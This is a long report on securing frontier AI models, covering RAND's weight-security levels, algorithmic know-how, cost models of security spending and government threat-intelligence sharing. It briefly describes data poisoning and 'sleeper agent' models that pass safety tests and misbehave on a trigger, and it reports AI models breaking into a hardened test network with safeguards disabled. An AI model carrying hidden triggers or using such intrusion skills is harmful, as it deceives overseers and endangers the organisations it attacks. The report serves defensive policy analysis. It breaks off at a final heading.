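# Who Secures Frontier AI: The Division of Work Between Government and Developers

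## What has to be protected, from whom, and who holds it

Frontier AI security means protecting frontier models, and the people, data and machines behind them, from theft, tampering and disruption. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few private companies, most of them American, train these models and usually also run them, selling access over the internet. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Potential attackers range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states, which private firms do not ordinarily expect to hold off on their own. Governments know a good deal about hostile states but do not run the models.

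### The assets and the harms

Most of the literature starts with the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, argues for protecting them first. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and method, and a thief who has them avoids nearly all of that spending. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A year later, AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the largest training runs at close to $1 billion, so a thief would now save even more. The developer also cannot monitor the thief's queries or block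 the dangerous ones.

The second asset is algorithmic know-how, the techniques and design choices that make one company's models better or cheaper than another's. The third is training data, though developers seldom have exclusive control of it because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from aggregators. The fourth is the computing clusters, which house the specialised chips that train and run models. The last is customer access, which consists of the accounts and the application programming interface (API) through which customers' software sends questions to a model. An attacker who abuses this access can collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them without ever accessing the weights.

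The most attractive target for theft may be an unreleased model. Developers use new models internally for months before release. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign rival that wants to lead would have to steal a model during those months, because stealing it after release would only help the rival follow.

Tampering means changing a model, or the data and code that shape it, without the developer's knowledge. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output, and 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Because developers now use models to help build the next ones, a planted fault could spread to later models. Disruption means putting the cluster or the service out of action. RAND set tampering and disruption aside to concentrate on stolen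 weights, so its security levels, which much of the field now uses, measure almost only resistance to copying.

### Why a model in use is harder to guard than a file in a vault

A commercial model's weights are in regular use, so a developer can't just encrypt them and lock them away on a disconnected machine. The model has to answer customers at all hours, researchers fine-tune it (adjust it with further training), engineers work on its speed, and some customers run it on their own premises. RAND counted five separate settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations at other organisations.

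The technical difficulty is protecting the weights while a chip is using them. Encryption covers stored data and data crossing a network, but a chip ordinarily needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, operators copy the finished weights onto many accelerators (specialised AI chips), often in another company's data centre, and leave them there for long periods. Someone renting a neighbouring virtual machine, another chip on the same internal network, or a person with a probe on the wiring can then intercept the weights without interrupting the service.

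Confidential computing is the main technical answer so far. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes hardware that encrypts memory during processing, proves to an outside party exactly which code it is running, and narrows the channels through which data can leave. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. *CloakLM* reports that weights already in a chip's own memory can still be reconstructed, and proposes scrambling their physical layout there as a further layer of protection.

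Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, or impossible in a working company. RAND proposes to address this disagreement by letting staff use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and the AI companies, searched the public record, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job candidates, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. Strength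 in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, perfect software security is of little use if a second, forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly guarded server.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The resource figures below are from the definitions reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

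| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | One measure the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication: staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
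| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | More than one person must approve sensitive access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

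The SL4 measure takes advantage of the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text. A physical cap on the rate at which data leaves can let answers through while greatly slowing the theft of a full copy. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to leave. Some of RAND's experts thought the cap enormously useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

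The levels rest on expert judgement, which is less certain for the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but above that some believed SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions reflect this uncertainty. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to achieve it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is now available as a draft standard for that level. RAND also warned that it probably underestimates state attackers, since most of their operations never become public.

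Still, the scale gave companies and officials shared terms for describing security, which they had lacked. Google, for example, described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with "RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers. That level is meant to stop a single professional attacker working for a few weeks.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

The 2026 RAND report applies the same method to what it calls algorithmic insights, the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who acquires such methods can therefore use them to offset a shortage of chips.

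Drawing on 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and defined five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. Six of the vectors are new, including former employees, conversations steered to draw out secrets, and shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in a café or on a train). These can all leak an idea, even though none would get terabytes of weights out of a building.

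Defences for model weights rely on their size and location, because a company can keep a large file in a few places, count the copies and monitor transfers out. An insight is often spread across code, design documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of the most valuable insights can be stated briefly. Participants in the RAND workshop observed that the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. There is also a limit to how few people can know a technique, since the engineers who are supposed to apply it have to understand it.

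RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single person or machine holds all of it. At the second level, staff informally share information only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth separates them cryptographically. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected insights ends, and staff face travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so compartmentalisation hinders the research it is meant to protect. RAND's experts did not much dispute the need for these measures or their drawbacks, but they disagreed on whether the need justified the drawbacks. Those with a cybersecurity background were more sceptical of shielded, soundproofed rooms than those from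 intelligence.

A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight immediately gains less from it than from stolen weights. For a well-equipped rival, the insight may be worth more because it improves every later model, not just one.

### What AI has done to the price of an attack

RAND measured attackers in people, time and money. AI models are now changing what attackers can do with a given amount of each. The best evidence is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and it had three OpenAI models try to break into it.

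Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the fictional company as one that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research zones, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and was told only its goal, which was to recover the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research zone's chief administrator account. That hash would give control of the zone's Windows systems.

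GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier, weakly defended network that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

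The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. A Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip breaking through the outer machines first. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

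$168 is about a sixth of the budget RAND's table gives an amateur. A language model does not give every amateur the capabilities of a state, because RAND's upper classes also have recruited insiders, intercepted communications and decades of accumulated access, none of which a model supplies. But skilled technical labour inside a network, which used to be one of the things that separated the classes, has become cheap. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

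The fact that the test was run with safeguards disabled is less reassuring here than it would be elsewhere, because safeguards restrain a developer's customers. Someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, in conditions much closer to those of the test. The same is true of anyone who downloads a model whose weights are public. Haigh put these public models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to have comparable hacking ability during 2027.

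### Who is involved

The developers hold the weights and most of the know-how, but not everything around them. The chips often belong to someone else, and much of what anyone knows about hostile states is in the hands of intelligence agencies. These are the main parties:

- Developers train the models, employ the people who understand them and decide who gets access.
- Cloud and data-centre operators run many of the buildings and machines on which the weights sit.
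- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence for the United States, and its AI Security Center works with industry on protecting AI systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions and foreign espionage inside the United States.
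- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and develops best practice.
- Britain's NCSC advises organisations on cyber defence and helps with serious attacks.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.
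- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers work on shared threat models and safety practices.

RAND addressed its 2024 measures to AI companies, left government action out of scope, and listed the roles of different actors as future work. Some of those roles are already clear, since only a developer can redesign its own systems and only a state can lawfully spy on another state. It is still unclear who should gather information about attackers, set the security requirements, check that developers meet them, and pay for protection that no company would buy for its own benefit.

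## Why neither government nor developers can do the whole job

Securing a frontier model takes a great many separate tasks, and the question of whether government or industry should be responsible for "AI security" lumps them all together. It is easier to assign one task at a time, using four tests:

- Who has the information the task requires?
- Who has the legal authority to do it?
- Who bears the loss if nobody does it?
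- Who controls the system where the work has to happen?

A party can do a task if it has the necessary information, authority and control, and it has a reason to pay for the task if it would bear the loss from failure. The table applies these tests to three tasks, with very different results.

| | Detecting a state hacking group | Revoking a stolen credential | Funding tamper-resistant hardware |
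|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Agencies know the group's activity abroad; the developer has the traces on its own network | The developer, though an agency may hear of the theft first | Chip designers know how to build it; agencies know how states attack chips |
| Legal authority | Only the state may spy on the group; the developer may monitor its own systems | The developer | Anyone may pay |
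| Loss | The developer and the public | The developer first, and the public if the weights go too | Mostly the public |
| Control | The developer, on its own network only | The developer or its cloud supplier | The chipmaker, then whoever runs the data centre |

### Three tasks

Detecting a state hacking group means linking scattered traces, such as a network address or a piece of malicious software, to one organisation and recognising its next attempt. An intelligence agency can follow the group abroad by intercepting its communications or getting into the servers it works from. A company that did this would usually be committing a crime. But the agency does not usually see a developer's login records and file transfers, where the group leaves traces once it is inside. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies hold valuable threat intelligence,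 and that some of what agencies know may be too sensitive to share because it would expose sources or methods. So a developer may notice an odd login without knowing who is behind it, while an agency that knows the group's habits may be unaware that it has reached that company.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. When one is stolen, someone has to cancel it, end the sessions it opened, issue a replacement and check what the thief touched, all on systems that the developer or its cloud supplier administers. An agency may learn of the theft first, for instance by finding the credential on a hostile server, but it can then do little except warn the developer. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours to take over a hardened network, so a warning delayed two days by declassification could easily arrive too late.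 Giving the agency direct control of the developer's accounts would let it act without contacting the developer first, but it would also create another set of powerful credentials to steal.

The hardware task is a funding problem. *AI Security Priorities* describes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and perform all computation on them internally. Unlike today's confidential computing, which protects memory on ordinary processors, the module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions for an attacker to exploit. It would also have to resist an attacker who has the device in a laboratory and can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not explicitly written to cover state attackers. Leading firms estimate that protection against them would take 18 months to four years to develop, and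 the complete module is probably several years from production.

A developer could legally pay for this work but would bear the whole cost, while rivals could later buy similar devices and the public would get much of the benefit.

### How much security a developer would buy

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a simple model of security spending that shows how large this problem can become. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates the model and sets out its limits.

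Suppose that an attack is certain to come, which is a reasonable simplification for a frontier developer. Let v be the probability that it succeeds with the developer's existing defences, z the additional spending on security, and a the effectiveness of that spending. In the simplest form of one of Gordon and Loeb's two formulas, the probability of a breach is

v / (az + 1).

Each further reduction costs more than the last. If a is 0.01 per million dollars, the first $100 million halves the risk, the next halving costs $200 million, and the one after that costs $400 million.

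If a breach would cost the developer L, it does best by minimising its expected loss plus its spending:

vL / (az + 1) + z.

The minimum comes where the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives avL / (az + 1)² = 1, and therefore

z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a.

(When avL is below 1, the best additional spending is zero.)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume v = 0.2, a = 0.01 per million dollars, a loss to the developer of $5 billion, and a total loss to society, including the developer, of $50 billion. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI company.

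| | Spending that is best for the developer | Spending that is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss taken into account | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Additional security spending | $216 million | $900 million |
| Remaining probability of a breach | 6.3% | 2% |
| Developer's spending plus its own expected loss | $532 million | $1 billion |
| Spending plus society's expected loss | $3.4 billion | $1.9 billion |

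The developer in this example spends $216 million because spending more would cost it more than it saved, not because it is careless or ignorant. Raising its spending to $900 million would leave it about $468 million worse off and society about $1.5 billion better off.

Better security products alone would not close the gap. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This developer's expected loss is $1 billion (a 20% chance of losing $5 billion), so it would never rationally spend more than about $370 million, however good the available products were.

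A large public loss justifies more spending on security, but the same reasoning also limits how much more. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report to the US Department of Homeland Security, includes a later paper that adds externalities, meaning losses that fall on other people. In that paper, externalities raise the socially best level of spending by no more than 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, that ceiling is about $3.3 billion and the actual increase is $684 million.

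### How far to trust the model

Callegaro and colleagues list several simplifications in the original model. It is static, so its parameters never change and a firm cannot use it to decide when to spend. It treats the firm as risk-neutral, meaning that a 1% chance of losing $50 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $500 million. It also leaves out the fact that defences age and that attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a new software flaw. In Callegaro and colleagues' simulations, a firm that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one with a fixed plan.

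Some of these simplifications matter more for an AI developer than for an ordinary company. The assumption of risk-neutrality is hard to defend when a loss can't be undone, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The smooth curve is also misleading at the top end, because a partly built secure weight module gives no protection.

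The model assumes that one firm's defences do not affect anyone else's chance of being attacked, and dropping that assumption could reverse the conclusion. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to cover diversion, where stronger defences send the attacker to another target. If a state wants a frontier model and does not mind whose, some of a developer's spending only moves the theft to a rival, and developers could end up spending too much on outdoing each other. Such overspending seems less likely for the most expensive defences, which no developer yet has in full, but diversion is still a reason to want protection across the whole industry instead of at one company.

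There is some evidence that firms leave out other people's losses when they decide what to spend on security. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found that they gave externalities little if any consideration. The team also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, the security firm RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Companies raised their security spending sharply after a breach. The breach often hurt that year's earnings, but the long-term effect on measures such as the share price was usually not significant. A developer's private loss may therefore be smaller than the headlines after a breach suggest. However, these companies were retailers, a bank and a security firm a decade ago, and a frontier developer that lost its weights would lose its main product.

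### What the experts in *AI Security Priorities* wanted first

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to rank the work that remains. Researchers from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, sent 30 interview invitations, conducted five interviews, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the projects for difficulty, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one.

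A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, for instance by committing in advance to sanctions, ranked first in importance. Only a state can carry out that sort of threat. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second, and public-private partnerships to pay for large security investments ranked sixth. The workshop scored a narrower version of the second-place project, in which the government would share intelligence with AI companies. The researchers then merged it with the seventh-place project, on organisations for exchanging information, and a third project, on incident reporting.

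The exact order deserves little weight. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. On this scale deterrence averaged 46.89, intelligence sharing 46.75 and partnerships 38.50. If all 14 participants scored a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points, far more than the 0.14 points between first and second place. Two such changes would lift partnerships above both. On the original scale, participants agreed more closely about intelligence sharing than about deterrence, so its high place looks more secure.

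The researchers also estimated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its importance by its difficulty and by one plus the number of efforts already under way. The government projects did much worse on this measure, with partnerships scoring 0.17 and intelligence sharing 0.14. An online collection of security guidance scored 2.29, even though the workshop had rated it far less important. An easier project can be worth doing first, but that doesn't make it a substitute for the harder ones.

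Several of the paper's authors disclose a commercial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to frontier developers and governments, and two of the three founded the company and hold shares. The disclosure lists partnerships, standards, audits and red-team specifications among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check the method and recommendations for bias. The risk of bias in the importance scores is lower because the workshop participants produced them, not the authors. However, half of the participants came from industry, which would receive much of the public money that a partnership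 provides.

The partnership chapter also estimates that developers could reach RAND's SL3 security level in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. It estimates that SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, would take at least five years and require active support from the national security agencies. The workshop did not score these estimates, and the chapter gives no calculation for them.

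The SL3 estimate is compatible with where developers seem to be. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. The SL5 estimate is less encouraging because it is no shorter than it was two years ago. SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's original study in 2024, also said that the necessary measures could take five years.

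### Whether only government can supply the top level

*AI Security Priorities* states that only government has the authorities and capabilities that SL5 requires. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that private companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". A company can raise more resources and buy or build many tools, but it cannot acquire the authority to spy on a foreign intelligence service.

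SL5 would involve an isolated data centre, which a developer could build with its own money, and tamper-resistant hardware, which commercial firms would design. The US Department of Energy would be a useful partner because its sites already protect nuclear materials and secret research, but it would mostly contribute experience, existing facilities and money. The standard does not have to come from the state either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-governmental effort to write one.

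Developers need government help with counterintelligence and some security testing. Discovering that a promising job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service usually takes inside knowledge of that service. For testing, developers can hire red teams to imitate most attackers, but *AI Security Priorities* reports that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states, whose methods are largely secret. A government agency that knows those methods could try them on a developer's defences before an enemy does.

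Developers need government help to reach SL5, but they can do most of the work without it. A state will look for the weakest point, so a developer with perfect hardware would still fall short without help against planted employees. But it could do years of engineering before the lack of that help became the main obstacle, and it has no good reason to wait for a government programme before starting.

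The sources for the claim also overlap. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a government programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared support, to give the United States the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. The three publications are therefore closer to one well-informed view developed over time than to three independent findings.

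Government could not supply SL5 alone either. It knows relatively little about what happens inside the developers, as CSET points out. In earlier partnerships on sensitive technology, government was usually the main developer, as *AI Security Priorities* observes, and could build in security requirements from the start. With frontier AI, it has to ask a company to change a system that the company designed and already runs.

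### State authority and public money

Some security work requires the state because even a developer with unlimited money could not lawfully do it. The developer could not intercept a foreign agency's communications, impose sanctions or prosecute a thief. It could not investigate a job applicant with the legal powers behind a government security clearance, read classified reports without permission, or negotiate with another state. It also could not bind its competitors to the same security rules, and without shared rules the most careful company could end up with the highest costs.

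The remaining tasks need money, engineers and time. They include the secure weight module, isolated buildings, and long-term research into safer ways to give customers access to a model. CSET suggests that the US defence and intelligence research agencies should fund that research. Developers could pool their money for some of these tasks, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. If most of the benefit goes to the public, there is also a fair argument for the public paying part of the cost.

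Authority and money do different things for a developer, and one does not replace the other. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, executives said that grants, cost sharing and tax breaks would do most to increase their firms' security spending, while information sharing, technical assistance and faster clearances would do little. This is consistent with the workshop that ranked intelligence sharing near the top, because the executives were asked about the size of their budgets, and a good warning helps a company direct the budget it has. Firms offered a choice of government help can also be expected to prefer financial help.

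A government that subsidises security can easily pay for protection a developer would have bought anyway. In the worked example, the developer would spend the first $216 million without a subsidy. Public money would change the outcome only for the next $684 million, and the developer would need about $468 million of that from the government to be no worse off. A real government would not know any of these figures, and developers would have good reason to understate what they planned to spend. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, objects more generally that the usual case for intervention assumes government will correct the market without adding distortions. This objection is strongest for routine protection, which developers already buy, and weaker for hardware built to withstand attacks by a state, which a developer may not buy without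 outside money.

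## Threat intelligence from government to developers

Threat intelligence is knowledge of who is attacking, what they want and how they work, in a form a defender can use. Commercial security firms sell it, but they gather most of it from their customers' networks and the open internet, so they tend to see an attack after it has started somewhere. An intelligence agency that reads the attackers' messages can sometimes learn of an attack while it is still being planned. *AI Security Priorities* describes frontier developers as having limited access to such classified intelligence. The hard part is getting it to them in time, with enough detail left in to be useful.

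### One warning from end to end

The following case is invented, including its timings. A US agency intercepts messages between members of a state hacking group. The group plans to pose as recruiters and send a job description containing malicious software to technicians at a contractor that maintains data centres for a frontier developer. It wants their passwords for the remote maintenance system. The messages contain the names of 12 technicians, the address of the server that will control the software, and a start date for the attack, six days away.

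| Step | Ends on day | What happens | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0 | The agency intercepts the messages | Whatever the group discussed elsewhere |
| Assessment | 3 | Analysts translate the messages and judge who wrote them and whether the plan is serious | Details the analysts cannot confirm |
| Protecting the source | 8 | Officials cut anything that would show the group that someone is reading its messages | The 12 names, the start date and the contractor's identity |
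| Delivery | 10 | The agency finds someone at the developer who may receive the warning | Answers to follow-up questions, if that person has no security clearance |
| Search | 11 | The developer looks through its logs for the server address and for odd maintenance sessions | Activity on the contractor's own laptops, whose logs the developer does not hold |
| Action | 11 | The developer resets maintenance passwords and closes suspicious sessions | A day of maintenance work |
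| Report back | 14 | Lawyers approve a summary of the findings for the agency | Customer and employee details, and some of the context |

The group starts on day 6, so the developer has to look for an intruder it might have kept out. Protecting the source takes the longest and does the most damage. Only someone who had seen the group's list would know those 12 names, so if all 12 technicians changed their passwords on the same afternoon, the group could guess that someone had seen the list.

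Federal agencies report that threat intelligence loses value even when they share it with each other. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, covers seven federal departments and offices in 2023 and 2024. Treasury officials told inspectors that intelligence from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that declassified versions often arrived without any context. Treasury's security operations centre received information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act on.

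The inspectors still rated most of this sharing as timely. Their definition of "timely" includes "as quickly as operationally possible", so slow sharing can count as timely if it could not have been faster. These agencies also have cleared staff and secure networks, which private companies mostly lack.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Analysts can write a version for release alongside the secret one, rather than after the assessment is finished. They can also look for the same server address in public sources and, if they find it, share it from those. The agency could also ask the developer to reset the passwords of all its maintenance contractors, which would hide the 12 names among several hundred. This would disrupt more work, but the developer might accept that if it trusted the agency enough to act without an explanation.

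### How a warning changes the odds

Suppose the developer's systems handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. (A session is one continuous connection by a user or program.) Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This sounds excellent, but 0.1% of nearly a million is about 1,000 false alarms a day, against 9.9 real ones. The share of alerts that are real is

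(hostile × 0.99) / (hostile × 0.99 + harmless × 0.001),

which comes to about 1%. If an analyst needs half an hour per alert, checking them all takes 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

A warning that names the contractor lets the developer concentrate on that company's 10,000 sessions, 8 of which are hostile. With the same detector, about 44% of alerts now point to hostile sessions, and checking the day's alerts takes nine hours.

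| Where the developer looks | Sessions | Hostile | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| All outside contractors | 100,000 | 8 | 7.9 | 100 | 7% |
| The contractor in the warning | 10,000 | 8 | 7.9 | 10 | 44% |
| The same contractor, after most of the attackers have moved on | 10,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 17% |

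For 44% of its alerts to be real without the warning, the developer would need a detector with a false-alarm rate 80 times lower. In the table's invented case, removing the contractor's name cuts that share to 7%, and a delay that lets the group shift most of its activity cuts it to 17%.

The general search still has to continue, because two of the ten hostile sessions are outside the contractor's accounts. If the warning is wrong and the hostile sessions are spread evenly, the share falls back to 1% and the analysts have spent their day searching the wrong accounts. The 99% is also optimistic, because an intruder with a real technician's password may look much like the technician.

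### Which intelligence stays useful

An indicator, such as the address of an attacker's control server, is the easiest kind of intelligence to use because software can search for it automatically. It is also the easiest for the attacker to change. An attacker can rent a new server in an afternoon, so an indicator may stay current for only days or weeks, although it can still help a defender search old logs.

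Knowledge of a group's methods lasts longer and may stay useful for months or years. A group that poses as recruiters has trained people and written software to do so, and it won't abandon that method because one server stopped working. Aaron Warner, whose company ProCircular responds to breaches, gave an example in IT Brew's *Q&A* (2026). His team used to phone FBI agents who specialised in particular groups. An agent might explain that a group had often stolen data in the past but had recently switched to ransomware (locking up a victim's files for payment), so the team need not spend time looking for stolen data. Groups do change their methods, though, and a frontier developer would be unwise to skip that search just because a group had not been seen stealing data for three months.

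Intelligence about attackers' intentions probably stays current the longest, because a state that has decided it wants a company's model weights may want them for years. It doesn't help an engineer decide what to block on a given day, but it is useful for larger decisions, such as whether to pay for an isolated data centre or which employees need protection from foreign recruiters.

Victim notification, in which an agency tells a company that an attacker is already inside its systems, goes out of date faster than any other kind of threat intelligence. It is also the most valuable kind while it is current, because the company no longer has to wonder whether its alerts are real. A good arrangement for a developer would deliver notifications within hours and devote most of the remaining effort to attackers' methods and intentions. The largest American programme concentrated on indicators instead.

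### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 as a free, voluntary exchange. A participant's computer sends an indicator in a standard format, software checks it for personal information, and CISA passes it to the other participants in real time without naming the sender. AIS has three unclassified streams: one for federal agencies, one for everyone who accepts the terms of use, and a small one for organisations that sign a further agreement.

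Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) peaked early, falling from 304 participants in 2020 to 88 in 2023 before rising to 105 in 2024. These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The inspectors faulted CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants.

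The number of indicators varied far more, falling from about 12 million in 2020 to 0.8 million in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It then rose to 10.3 million in 2024. One private company that joined in March 2024 accounted for 89% of the public stream and 83% of the federal one. It added over 4 million indicators to each, so the total very likely counts many indicators twice. Without that company, the 2024 figure would be about 1.5 million.

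Defense One (2022) reported that although the number of indicators had grown, DHS inspectors found that most lacked the context a decision-maker would need to act. The inspectors blamed limited software, too few staff and outside factors. CISA has since added a score that participants can use to filter what they receive. Commerce Department officials nevertheless told inspectors for the 2025 joint report that many AIS indicators lacked enough information to show whether they were still relevant. Other users told CISA that the volume bothered them less than the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their own sector. Treasury's security operations centre chose to get AIS data through a commercial aggregator instead of directly.

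The private participants whom the DHS inspectors interviewed found AIS useful. However, only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

In 2023, CISA also shared 2,315 secret indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies through a separate service. It closed the service that December after concluding that the results of sharing classified indicators did not justify the cost of technology and staff. This is evidence against building a secret data feed for AI developers, but weaker evidence against secret briefings. Indicators go out of date faster than other kinds of intelligence, so a briefing on a state's methods might justify the expense of protecting it.

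### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the NSA's service

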